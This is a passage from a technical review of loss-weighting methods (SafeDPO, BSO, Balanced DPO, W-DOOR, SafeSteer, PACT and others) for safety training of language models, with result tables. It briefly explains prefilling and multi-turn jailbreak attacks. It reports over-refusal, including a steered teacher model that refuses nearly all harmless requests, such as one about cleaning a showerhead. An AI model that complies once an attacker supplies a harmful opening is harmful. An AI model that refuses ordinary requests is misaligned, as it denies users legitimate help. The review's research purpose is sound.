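The term in square brackets gives the direction of the update, towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the pair's weight, which is 0.88 when the reward margin $m$ is −2, 0.50 when it is 0 and 0.12 when it is 2. A pair on which the model has moved the wrong way, with a margin of −2, therefore counts about seven times as much as one on which it has moved the right way, with a margin of 2.

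The weight depends on how far the model has moved since training began, not on which response it currently finds more likely. At the first step the model and the reference model are identical, so every pair has a weight of 0.50, even if the model strongly favours the harmful answer. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, object that DPO gives pairs of unlikely responses the same weight as pairs of likely ones. Their method, Suan, sets the weight directly to

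$$\sigma\Bigl(\log\frac{P_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{P_\theta(y^+\mid x)} - \tau\Bigr),$$

with $\tau = 1$. If the log-ratio is 3, so that the model clearly favours the rejected response, the weight is 0.88. If it is −3, the weight is 0.02. A separate term keeps both responses close to their original probabilities.

As printed, this formula has the same length problem as Antibody's scores. A short refusal can be far more likely than any single long harmful answer, even in a model that usually complies, so such a pair would get almost no weight.

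### SafeDPO's reordering and safety margin

Preference data usually records which response people found more helpful, and the more helpful answer to a dangerous question is often the unsafe one. In those cases, ordinary DPO would train the model towards the unsafe answer. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists several variants that try to prevent this, including SACPO, which treats safety as a constraint on the optimisation.

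One of the simplest variants is *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which needs a label marking each response as safe or unsafe. If the chosen response is safe, SafeDPO keeps the pair as it is. If only the rejected response is safe, it swaps the two, and if both are unsafe, it discards the pair.

SafeDPO then subtracts a safety margin, $\Delta$, from the reward margin of every pair with one safe and one unsafe response:

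$$L = -\log\sigma(m - \Delta).$$

Since $\Delta$ is a constant, the direction of the update stays the same and only the weight changes, from $\sigma(-m)$ to $\sigma(\Delta - m)$:

| Reward margin | Weight, $\Delta = 0$ | Weight, $\Delta = 2$ | Weight, $\Delta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Kim and colleagues used a safety margin of $\Delta = 10$ and $\beta = 0.1$ in their main experiments. At these settings, the weight falls to 0.50 only when the reward margin reaches 10, which requires the log-ratio between the two responses to grow by 100. Most safe–unsafe pairs therefore probably keep a weight near 1 for much of training, so the large safety margin effectively disables DPO's own weighting for them.

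The weight can't exceed 1, which limits how much the margin can increase the influence of scarce data. Suppose the 72 safety examples and 7,168 ordinary ones from earlier were preference pairs. The safety pairs would start with 1.0% of the total weight under ordinary DPO and 2.0% with $\Delta = 10$. Their share would then rise to about 8% once the ordinary pairs had reached a reward margin of 2.

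Kim and colleagues prove that the safety margin leaves the best possible solution unchanged. After the reordering, the safe response is always the preferred one, so the loss on a pair of safe and unsafe responses keeps falling as the unsafe response's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of $\Delta$. The perfect-fit objection therefore applies here too, but a large margin can still do harm during training. At $\Delta = 50$ the models became less helpful, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the constant full-strength push against unsafe responses.

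### Whether the gain comes from the order or the weight

Further experiments by Kim and colleagues help separate the two parts of SafeDPO. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, and used another model to judge the answers. These are the shares of safe answers when they added the same safety margin to DPO on differently prepared pairs:

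| Pairs | $\Delta = 0$ | $\Delta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered by helpfulness | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| Ordered by helpfulness, unsafe winners dropped | 50.5% | 62.1% |
| Ordered by which response is safer | 76.8% | 93.9% |
| SafeDPO | high, but only plotted | 97.2% |

In the top row, the safety margin raises the reward margin of a pair with an unsafe winner and a safe loser by 10 instead of lowering it. The pair's weight therefore starts at about 0.00005, which nearly removes it from training. The first two rows then differ mainly in the pairs where both responses are unsafe, which are dropped only in the second row. Dropping those pairs seems to account for the 10.5-point difference in the right-hand column.

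SafeDPO uses the pairs from the second row plus the pairs it has swapped. Adding the swapped pairs raised the share of safe answers from 62.1% to 97.2%. The largest gain therefore came from correcting the order of the responses, which no positive weight can do.

When the preference pairs already favoured the safer response, adding the margin cut unsafe answers from 23.2% to 6.1%. Kim and colleagues describe the improvements from the margin alone as modest, which understates its effect on these pairs.

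Human raters judged 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers safe, compared with 43% for the model before preference training and 93.2% for Safe RLHF, a more complicated method with separate reward and cost models.

Cherednichenko and Klypa's experiments also suggest that the order of the responses within each pair accounts for most of the improvement in safety. They trained eight base models to follow instructions and then applied each preference method to PKU-SafeRLHF. For ordinary DPO, they apparently put the safe response first in every pair. Averaged over four safety tests and all eight models, the attack success rate was 41.8% before preference training, 6.1% with DPO and 3.6% with SafeDPO.

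Some of SafeDPO's remaining lead may come from models no longer giving useful answers. On everyday instructions, a judge scored the SafeDPO version of Gemma-2 at 2.13 out of 5, compared with 3.58 for the DPO version and 4.37 before preference training. Suan had a higher attack success rate, 11.7%, but caused much less over-refusal.

### Deriving the margin instead of choosing it

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, object that SafeDPO's margin is a heuristic, added to the loss without a derivation. They start from a reward that subtracts a penalty $C$ from every unsafe response. If $p$ is the chance that people find $y^+$ more helpful than $y^-$, and $s^+$ and $s^-$ are 1 for unsafe responses and 0 for safe ones, the best model under this reward has the reward margin

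$$m^* = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - C\,(s^+ - s^-).$$

Suppose $y^+$ is a refusal that only 20% of people find more helpful than a harmful plan, and $C$ is 10. The target is then −1.4 + 10 = 8.6. If the training loss measures distance from this target as logistic regression does, it is exactly SafeDPO's loss with $\Delta = C$, so the safety margin follows from the penalty.

However, the derivation assumes that the pairs keep their original order. In practice, BSO also swaps and drops pairs as SafeDPO does, because a very large $C$ makes training unstable. After the swap, the safe response is always the preferred one, so $p$ is 1 and the target is infinite for any $C$. The theory explains the margin on unaltered data but not the combination of margin and swapping that both methods use.

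BSO's practical alternative is a different weight. Nguyen and colleagues show that a whole family of losses has the same ideal solution but weights pairs differently. They argue that safe–unsafe pairs should be able to count for much more than others, which SafeDPO's limit of 1 prevents. For a safe–unsafe pair, let $R = e^{C-m}$, and for a pair with two safe responses, let $R = e^{-m}$. Their preferred weight is

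$$w = \frac{R^{1+\lambda} + R^{-\lambda}}{4}.$$

A pair of safe responses starts with a weight of 0.50, as in DPO. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a safe–unsafe pair starts at about 101 when $C = 5$ and about $10^{15}$ when $C = 30$, the best value tested.

If the code uses the printed formula, a single safe–unsafe pair would far outweigh all the other pairs in its batch, and training on that batch would ignore helpfulness. Nguyen and colleagues clip the gradient and use an optimiser that works much like Adam, which would keep the updates small but would not restore the other pairs' influence. Since the trained models remained helpful, the code may limit the weights in some way that the paper doesn't describe.

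Nguyen and colleagues tested BSO on two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, and report, only in plots, that it was both safer and more helpful than SafeDPO on each. On Qwen, where they searched for the best $C$ and $\lambda$, BSO was only slightly safer. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.6 or more made both safety and helpfulness fall sharply, and values of $C$ of 40 or more also gave worse results. They report no similar search for SafeDPO's margin, so tuning could explain some of the difference between the methods.

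A single safety margin can also leave a model relatively unsafe on some kinds of harm. *Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a separate margin for each harm category and adjusts it during training.

### Separate weights for the two responses

DPO weights the push towards the chosen response and the push away from the rejected one equally. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Balanced DPO, which weights each response separately, according to how well the model "comprehends" it. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) goes further and weights parts of a response.

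The measure of comprehension is how much the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty about the next token:

$$I(x,y) = H(y) - H(y\mid x).$$

Here $H(y \mid x)$ is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over the response. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. $H(y)$ is the same average computed without the prompt. Zhao and colleagues call the difference mutual information.

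Entropy measures how certain the model's next-token prediction is, not whether the prediction is correct. If the model assigns nearly all its probability to "Sure" as the first token, entropy there is low even when the actual response begins with "Sorry". So $I$ may be a weak indicator of how well the model understands a particular response.

The weights give less influence to the response with the higher score:

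$$\lambda^+ = \frac{2\,I(x,y^-)^\alpha}{I(x,y^+)^\alpha + I(x,y^-)^\alpha}, \qquad \lambda^- = \frac{2\,I(x,y^+)^\alpha}{I(x,y^+)^\alpha + I(x,y^-)^\alpha}.$$

The weights $\lambda^+$ and $\lambda^-$ always sum to 2, and $\alpha = 1.5$ worked best. At that value, if the chosen response scores 1.0 and the rejected one 0.5, $\lambda^+$ is 0.52 and $\lambda^-$ is 1.48, so training pushes the model away from the rejected response 2.8 times as strongly as it pushes it towards the chosen one.

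Multiplying the two halves of the reward margin by these weights would also change the pair's overall weight. Zhao and colleagues add a scaling factor that cancels this side effect, which leaves the gradient

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\bigl[\lambda^+\nabla\log P_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \lambda^-\nabla\log P_\theta(y^-\mid x)\bigr].$$

For harmful requests, the models studied tended to have higher scores on the safe responses. Balanced DPO therefore usually weakens the push towards the safe response and strengthens the push away from the unsafe one. This resembles the semantic loss of Lu and colleagues, which trains only on unsafe answers in its safety data.

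Zhao and colleagues trained each model on 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, half of them for harmful requests. These are the attack success rates on StrongReject, a set of plain harmful requests:

| Model | Before | DPO | SafeDPO | Balanced DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 19.5% | 16.0% | 13.5% | 8.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 52.9% | 29.7% | 27.8% | 26.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 32.5% | 21.2% | 19.5% | 14.4% |

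Balanced DPO was the safest method on all three models, though its lead on Mistral was small. Its task scores stayed close to those of ordinary DPO. Zhao and colleagues used only the harmful prompts from XSTest, so their results don't show whether over-refusal increased.

It is less clear why the method works. On Qwen, adding only the response weights lowered the rate from 16.0% to 14.7%. The percentages fit a test of 313 prompts, in which case the difference is four answers. Adding only the scaling factor lowered the rate to 13.4%, and adding both lowered it to 8.0%.

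The run with the scaling factor alone is also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't specify which response weights the factor used. If both weights were 1, the factor would also be 1, the run would be ordinary DPO, and its lead of 2.6 points would be due to chance. The factor may instead have used the unequal weights.

An earlier test supports the idea only weakly. Zhao and colleagues split the 20,000 pairs at the median difference in scores between the two responses and ran ordinary DPO on each half. Mistral was safer after training on the more balanced half, by 1.3 points on StrongReject and 4 points on the harmful XSTest prompts. The halves were the same size, so the amount of training can't explain these results, but the StrongReject difference again amounts to only about four answers.

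### Confidence as a soft label

The methods described so far assume that the chosen response in each pair is better than the rejected one. In *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025) instead estimate how likely this is to be true.

Their estimate comes from the model's own internal states. At each layer, a simple linear classifier scores the state at the last token of the response, and a small gating network combines the scores into one safety reward. If the chosen and rejected responses have rewards $R^+$ and $R^-$, the confidence in the pair is

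$$\gamma = \sigma\bigl(a\,(R^+ - R^-)\bigr),$$

where $a$ sets how sharply confidence responds to the difference. The classifiers continue to learn during training, since the model's internal states change.

The confidence serves as a soft label, meaning a target between 0 and 1 instead of a definite answer:

$$L = -\gamma\log\sigma(m) - (1-\gamma)\log\sigma(-m).$$

This is the same as including the pair in both orders, with weights of $\gamma$ and $1-\gamma$. The pair's weight in the gradient becomes $\gamma - \sigma(m)$, which is the ordinary DPO weight when $\gamma = 1$. When $\gamma = 0.9$, the weight is 0.78, 0.40 and 0.02 for reward margins $m$ of −2, 0 and 2.

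The weight reaches zero at a reward margin of 2.2 and is negative above that, so training then reduces the margin. A soft label therefore changes where training ends, just as weights do when the data contains contradictory answers. If the classifiers give a high probability that the pair is in the wrong order, the label can reverse that order.

Deng and colleagues also replaced the training pairs. They had the model write new answers and used the safety reward to sort them into chosen and rejected ones. Their results for Llama-2-7B, averaged over three test sets and two judges, separate this step from the soft labels:

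| Training | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| SFT | 28.0% |
| DPO on existing pairs | 25.7% |
| DPO on newly sampled pairs | 22.8% |
| Newly sampled pairs with soft labels | 21.4% |
| Repeated sampling with a separate reward model | 17.1% |

Two thirds of the improvement over ordinary DPO came from the new pairs and one third from the soft labels. But on the Do-Not-Answer test set, the soft labels raised the rate of unsafe answers from 16.1% to 25.3%, according to one of the judges.

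The full method barely helped Llama-2-13B, which gave unsafe answers about 25% of the time with it and 25.7% with DPO. For Qwen2.5-7B, Deng and colleagues report that the rate fell from 10.8% to 5.9%. But the six individual results behind the 5.9% figure average 7.2%, and two of them are identical to the DPO results, so there may be a copying error.

### How much safety data the methods used

None of these experiments shows what weighting can do for a developer with a few dozen safety pairs. All of them drew on PKU-SafeRLHF:

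| Method | Safety data | Training compared with the alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDPO | About 27,000 pairs before dropping any | Three epochs for all DPO variants, so fewer steps for those that drop pairs |
| BSO | About 27,000 pairs before dropping any | Three epochs for BSO, not stated for the others |
| Suan | About 27,000 pairs | One epoch for every method |
| Balanced DPO | 20,000 pairs | One epoch for every method |
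| Preference confidence | Existing pairs for the classifiers, plus newly sampled pairs | Extra sampling before training |

Balanced DPO and Suan offer the fairest comparisons of the losses because each trained all its methods for the same number of epochs, but neither varied the number of pairs. To show that a weighting method saves data, researchers would have to compare it with ordinary DPO on the same sets of, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 pairs, training both for the same number of steps.

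Some methods use fewer pairs. SAFER, for example, scores each pair by safety-related features inside a model and removes poor pairs. Because it either keeps or removes each pair, a gain from it would be evidence for cleaning the data, not for using finer weights.

A curriculum study from May 2026 found that training on 75% of the preference pairs matched or beat ordinary DPO on all of them. A curriculum presents training examples in a planned order, often from easy to hard. The result suggests that some of the pairs were unnecessary, but three quarters of a set the size of PKU-SafeRLHF would still be about 20,000 pairs. Showing that the order helped would also require a comparison with training on a random 75% of the pairs for the same number of steps.

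With very few pairs, a large safety margin might even be harmful. As ordinary DPO repeats a small set, the reward margins grow and the weights shrink, so the model memorises particular refusals more slowly. At a reward margin of 2, a pair has a weight of 0.12 in ordinary DPO but almost 1 with SafeDPO's safety margin of 10, so each further pass weights the same few examples about eight times as heavily.

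## Weighting the parts of a response that decide its safety

An example weight multiplies the loss on every token of a response, though only a few tokens may decide whether the response is safe. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) includes one of its training examples, a roughly 270-word refusal to explain how to break into a car. The first 16 words refuse, and most of the rest is about jail time, locksmiths and car insurance. Giving this example a weight of 10 multiplies the loss on the advice about locksmiths by 10, along with the loss on the refusal.

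Token weighting gives each token its own weight $a_t$:

$$-\sum_t a_t \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

An example weight is the special case in which every $a_t$ in a response is the same.

### How much the first words decide

Xiangyu Qi and co-workers introduced the term "shallow safety alignment" for safety training that mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, according to *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026). Prefilling attacks exploit this weakness. The attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer, and the model continues from there. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, such attacks worked 54.7% of the time on Llama-3-8B and 34.6% on Gemma-2-2B.

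Wang and colleagues tested how much a few tokens matter by changing their probabilities. They compared Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, with its chat version and picked the 50 tokens whose probability the chat version had raised most in answers to harmful requests. The top ten include "I", "cannot" and "provide", but also "or" and the comma. They made each of the 50 tokens about 148 times as likely, relative to all others, at every step of the base model's answers. The attack success rate fell from 33.5% to 0.5%. When they did the same with random tokens, it was 35.0%.

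This may overstate the tokens' importance. A model pushed that hard towards 50 tokens could write nonsense, which a judge would count as safe. When Wang and colleagues banned the 50 tokens instead, the rate rose only to 41.5%, so the model could mostly avoid harmful answers without them.

Hu and colleagues, who developed Alignment-Weighted DPO, found that refusing also takes little reasoning. They switched off the parts of Llama-2-7B-Chat that best distinguished right from wrong answers to common-sense questions. The model's accuracy on those questions fell from 41.4% to 23.8%, but its share of safe answers fell only from 100% to 99.6%. However, the harmful requests were plain, so recognising them may need little reasoning.

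If the first few words of a response matter so much to its safety, giving them more weight seems an efficient use of scarce data. But the model may learn only to start its answers with "I cannot", and still comply when an attacker supplies a different opening.

### Token weights from two models

Zhao and colleagues' method, W-DOOR, trains a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. The safety data contains 400 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The original model wrote the refusals, and a copy fine-tuned on 110 harmful examples wrote the harmful answers. During training, the input is a request followed by the first few tokens of the harmful answer, and the model learns to continue with the refusal.

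A second part of the loss pushes the model away from the full harmful answer $y^-$:

$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

The push away from the harmful answer weakens as that answer becomes less likely. Unlike DPO, W-DOOR trains the refusal separately, so the push towards the refusal can continue. A third part of the training uses 400 ordinary Alpaca examples to preserve the model's other abilities.

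The token weights apply only to the refusal. To compute them, Zhao and colleagues train another copy of the model with DPO and compare it with the original:

$$a_t = \left(\frac{P_{\text{DPO}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)^{1/\tau}.$$

A token gets a high weight if DPO made it much more likely. The temperature $\tau$, set to 5, keeps the weights from differing too much.

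Suppose the model has begun a harmful answer and the refusal to learn is "I cannot help with that." The last two columns of this made-up example show how strongly the first training step raises each token's score, which is $1 - P_{\text{ref}}$ without weights and $a_t(1 - P_{\text{ref}})$ with them:

| Token | Probability after DPO | Original probability | Weight | Push, unweighted | Push, weighted |
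|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.32 | 0.01 | 2.00 | 0.99 | 1.98 |
| cannot | 0.75 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 1.35 |
| help | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| with | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| that | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| full stop | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first two tokens get 60% of the training signal without weights and 73% with them. Ordinary training already puts the most emphasis on tokens to which the model assigns low probability, which is part of what the weights are meant to do. With $\tau = 1$, the share would be 97%, and the model would learn almost nothing from the rest of the example.

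The DPO copy is an imperfect guide. Zhao and colleagues found that, after a harmful opening, DPO models gave the tokens of a refusal a lower average probability than the original model did. They also acknowledge that the weights are noisy, though words such as "cannot" stand out when the training data includes harmful openings.

These are the attack success rates for prefilling and for conversations that lead up to a harmful request over several turns. DOOR is the same method without token weights:

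| Training | Llama-3-8B, prefilling | Llama-3-8B, multi-turn | Gemma-2-2B, prefilling | Gemma-2-2B, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 52.1% | 34.6% | 55.4% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 52.1% | 6.0% | 44.6% |
| SFT on refusals after harmful openings | 7.1% | 51.1% | 1.0% | 50.5% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 48.9% | 0.9% | 52.5% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 44.7% | 0.5% | 34.7% |

On Llama, training on refusals after harmful openings produced 93% of the 51.3-point improvement against prefilling, while the token weights contributed 2.1 points. The weights had their largest effect on multi-turn attacks against Gemma, where the percentages are consistent with 18 fewer successful attacks out of 101. On Llama, the difference in multi-turn attacks was only four conversations.

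Zhao and colleagues also tried other temperatures and a different weighting function, and the results against prefilling hardly changed, which suggests that the exact weights matter little. The effect on over-refusal is unclear. The reported rate rises from 40.7% with DOOR to 44.0% with W-DOOR, but the figures are identical for Llama and Gemma, which suggests a copying error.

### Separate weights for reasoning and answer

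Teaching a model to explain why a request is harmful might prevent it from learning only the wording of a refusal. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o write reasoning for 4,000 safety examples and 16,000 ordinary ones, and trained base models to reason before answering. Mistral-7B's attack success rate, averaged over 20 ways of disguising harmful requests, was 6.6% after this training and 30.2% after training on the same examples without reasoning.

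About 15% of the remaining failures combined safe reasoning with an unsafe answer, or the reverse. Alignment-Weighted DPO targets these cases. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and a judge scores the harmfulness of the reasoning, the answer and the whole response. The method pairs responses whose overall scores differ enough. If $d_r$ and $d_a$ are the differences between the chosen and rejected responses' scores for reasoning and answer, the loss is

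$$\frac{d_r}{d_r+d_a}\,L_{\text{DPO}}^{\text{reasoning}} + \frac{d_a}{d_r+d_a}\,L_{\text{DPO}}^{\text{answer}}.$$

Suppose the chosen response scores 1 on both parts, while the rejected one scores 2 for reasoning and 5 for its answer. The differences are −1 and −4, so the reasoning gets a weight of 0.2 and the answer 0.8. If the chosen response had the worse reasoning, with differences of +1 and −4, the weights would be −0.33 and 1.33. The negative weight would train the model towards the rejected response's safer reasoning, but nothing in the printed loss limits how far the model can move in that direction.

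The method lowered Mistral's rate further to 0.9%, while the model labelled DPO in the results had a rate of 3.8%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 0.8% and 1.0%. These gaps don't isolate the effect of the weights because, according to the description of the baselines, the DPO models learned from safety examples without written reasoning and from different preference pairs. Hu and colleagues also compared the two losses on the same pairs with Llama-3.1-8B. They report that the weighted version was safer and more capable, but show this only in plots.

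They also tried to make the trained models skip their reasoning, and report that the models stayed safe. This is reassuring, but it suggests the refusals don't depend on reasoning through each request.

### Masking tokens by reward

Hard selection can also work on tokens. *Equilibrate RLHF* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Adaptive Message-wise Alignment. In a chosen response, tokens with above-average rewards get a weight of 1 and the rest get 0. In a rejected response, tokens with average or lower rewards get a weight of 1 and the rest get 0. If the average is 0.4, tokens with rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 get weights of 1, 1 and 0 in a chosen response, and 0, 0 and 1 in a rejected one.

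The diagrams show this applied to single tokens, but the printed DPO formula multiplies the loss on the whole pair by one mask value. If the code follows the formula, the DPO version selects pairs instead of tokens.

Tan and colleagues also studied how much safety data is needed, always alongside about 260,000 general examples. Examples of harmful intent, such as insults or incitement, stopped helping much after about 3,000. Examples that teach the model about particular dangerous things, such as drug names or slurs, kept helping for longer. They therefore chose 10,000 examples with explicit harmful content, 3,000 with harmful intent and 1,000 with both. These are the shares of safe answers from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, and its average score on general benchmarks:

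| Training | BeaverTails | WildChat | Bal-Safe | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 20,000 safety examples | 95.3% | 84.7% | 69.9% | 79.3% |
| DPO, 60,000 safety examples | 98.2% | 90.5% | 76.6% | 71.0% |
| Masked DPO, 14,000 chosen examples | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% | 80.4% |

The smaller set did much better on Bal-Safe, which Tan and colleagues built from difficult prompts in their own search app. The 60,000 examples still gave the best result on BeaverTails and, with Llama 3, on WildChat.

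On the real-world prompts, masked DPO gave 90.2% safe answers, compared with 75.3% for ordinary DPO trained on the same 14,000 examples. That is an unusually large gain for a weighting method, but some of it may come from extra information, since human annotators supplied the rewards on which the mask is based. The figures also need some caution because those for prompts with harmful intent differ between the results table, which shows an improvement from 90.4% to 96.3%, and the accompanying text, which gives 83.4% and 94.3%. A developer with scarce safety data would also have far fewer than 14,000 examples.

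### SafeSteer's 100 prompts

In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) train a model on only 100 harmful prompts, with no written answers and no general data. The model learns from a modified copy of itself, called the teacher. To build the teacher, they compare the model's internal states on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions and add the difference to its internal state at every token. The teacher refuses almost everything, including 96% to 100% of harmless instructions. When asked how to clean a showerhead, for example, it warned that this could damage the user's health.

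The teacher then writes refusals to the harmless instructions. At each of the first five or seven token positions in each refusal, the method lists the 200 tokens whose probability the modification raised most. The 50 tokens that appear on the most lists become the safety tokens, $S$.

During training, the model writes eight answers to each harmful prompt. At each step of an answer, the loss compares its probabilities $p$ with the teacher's probabilities $q$, but only for the safety tokens:

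$$\sum_{v \in S} p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

All other tokens have a weight of 0. Each term of the printed loss is smallest when $p(v) = q(v)/e$, or about 37% of the teacher's probability, so the loss doesn't train the model to match the teacher. This may help explain why the trained models didn't learn to refuse everything, as the teacher does. They refused between 1% and 4% of ordinary instructions, about as many as before. When Li and colleagues rescaled both sets of probabilities to sum to one, which removes this effect, three of the four models became safer but all four lost general ability.

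The number of opening tokens used affects which words count as safety tokens. With only the first token, the list contained words such as "Sorry" and "Unfortunately". With the first seven, words such as "illegal" and "unethical" ranked highest. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of a deeper grasp of safety, but "illegal" could also be a phrase the model has learned. A prefilling test would be better evidence, but none of their seven safety benchmarks includes one.

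These are the average attack success rates on those benchmarks, with average scores for general ability:

| Model | Attack success before | SafeSteer | Safest other method | Ability before | Ability after SafeSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87% | 0.91% | 1.13% | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59% | 1.48% | 3.75% | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26% | 4.06% | 2.74% | 63.6 | 62.9 |
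| Llama-3-8B | 3.75% | 3.54% | 2.49% | 63.6 | 63.2 |

SafeSteer worked well on the Qwen models but barely changed Llama-3-8B, perhaps because Li and colleagues trained the Llama models with a tenth of the learning rate. The other methods used all or 40% of PKU-SafeRLHF, never just 100 prompts, so the comparison doesn't show how much data the choice of tokens saves.

W-DOOR did badly in these tests, lowering Llama-3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 66.3% to 1.4%. Zhao and colleagues had found almost no loss of ability on HellaSwag, but that test is multiple-choice and does not require the model to write out a solution. Li and colleagues also trained W-DOOR on the full preference dataset instead of 400 pairs.

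Applying SafeSteer's loss to the whole vocabulary, rather than to 50 tokens, lowered scores in mathematics and programming by 0.4 to 3.9 points. Li and colleagues report no safety results for the whole-vocabulary version, so there is evidence that the restriction protects other abilities, but not that it makes models safer.

SafeSteer also needs a model that can already refuse, because the teacher only strengthens an existing tendency. This rules out base models. All four models tested were fairly safe to begin with, so the results don't show whether SafeSteer could repair a model whose safety was badly damaged.

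### Carrying refusals into other languages

In many languages, safety data is scarce because good answers are expensive to write or translate. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own safety in English to train it in other languages. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model. It gets a harmful request in, for example, Bengali, along with the English version and an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. The student gets only the Bengali request and learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities. This method requires translated requests but no written answers.

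The weight on each token is the product of two numbers:

$$a_t = \left(1 - \frac{H_t}{\log 32}\right)\bigl(1 - P_{\text{student}}(y_t^*)\bigr).$$

$H_t$ is the entropy of the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, so the first factor is high when the teacher is certain. The second is high when the student gives a low probability to the teacher's top choice, $y_t^*$. If the first factor is 0.9 and the student gives $y_t^*$ a probability of 0.2, the weight is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the student's probability is 0.95 instead, the weight is 0.045. The method then scales the weights so that they average 1 over each answer.

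Qin and colleagues trained models on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested them in ten languages. In the version of the method where the student model writes the training answers, Llama-3-8B's average attack success rate on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful requests, fell from 21.2% to 3.3% without token weights and 2.0% with them. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 21.7% to 11.1% without the weights and 10.0% with them. More than 90% of the improvement came without the weights. But the weights helped by 0.4 to 2.9 points in all 16 comparisons, which covered four models, two benchmarks and two versions of the method. The weighting was fairly mild. Tokens that GPT-4o marked as critical to safety got about 1.6 times the weight of the others.

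The method also worked for languages not in the training data. In Swahili, Llama-3-8B's attack success rate fell from 69.5% to 4.1%. With the version where the teacher writes the answers, Qwen3-8B's rate in Swahili was still 63.8%, but only 6.7% of its answers were unsafe. Another 57.1% were invalid, which Qin and colleagues also count as failures. The attack success rate in this study therefore partly measures how well a model writes the language. Like SafeSteer, the method needs a model that is already safe, in this case in English.

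### Holding safety tokens in place

Wang and colleagues' method, PACT, uses safety tokens to keep a model safe while it learns a task. It adds a penalty to the ordinary loss on the task data when the model's probabilities for 50 safety tokens move away from those of the original model, and it needs no safety examples added to that data. It therefore suits a company whose customers upload suspect data, although finding the tokens requires a set of harmful prompts and the base version of the model.

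The penalty applies at every position in every answer, including solutions to mathematics problems, and is stronger for tokens that the original safety training affected more. It seems to compare only the proportions among the 50 tokens. If "I" fell from 60% to 3% and "cannot" from 20% to 1%, their proportions would stay the same and the penalty would not rise. In practice, the safety tokens' scores stayed much closer to their original values with PACT than with ordinary fine-tuning.

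Harmful task data also makes the original model a poor reference, because it too becomes less likely to refuse when given a harmful request and the start of a harmful answer. PACT therefore mixes in the predictions the original model makes from the answer without the request.

Wang and colleagues added these parts one at a time while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,500 news items and 500 harmful examples. Task accuracy stayed between 88.5% and 89.9%, and these were the attack success rates:

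| Penalty | StrongReject | JailbreakBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 52.0% | 95.0% |
| On all tokens | 36.7% | 35.0% | 73.0% |
| On 50 safety tokens only | 25.9% | 28.0% | 69.0% |
| With a weight for each safety token | 18.9% | 23.5% | 51.5% |
| With the answer-only reference | 6.7% | 5.5% | 10.5% |
| With that reference fading after the opening | 5.8% | 9.0% | 13.5% |

The weights lowered the rate on HarmBench by 17.5 points, and the better reference lowered it by another 41. Limiting that correction mostly to the opening of the answer made the model less safe on two of the three tests, so the later tokens seem to matter too.

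## What weighting costs in helpfulness and computation

Giving safety examples more weight can make a model safer by making it refuse more requests of every kind. A weighting method is only worth using if it improves safety at the same level of helpfulness, and several of the methods described so far have not clearly shown that they do this. Antibody's weights lowered task accuracy, training on low-gradient task examples produced the safest models but made them less accurate, and the models that DataRx made safer generally refused more harmless requests.

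### Comparing models at equal over-refusal

Suppose researchers train a model in four ways, with these made-up results:

| Training | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 20% | 10% |
| Equal weights, twice as many epochs | 10% | 25% |
| Method A | 10% | 25% |
| Method B | 13% | 10% |

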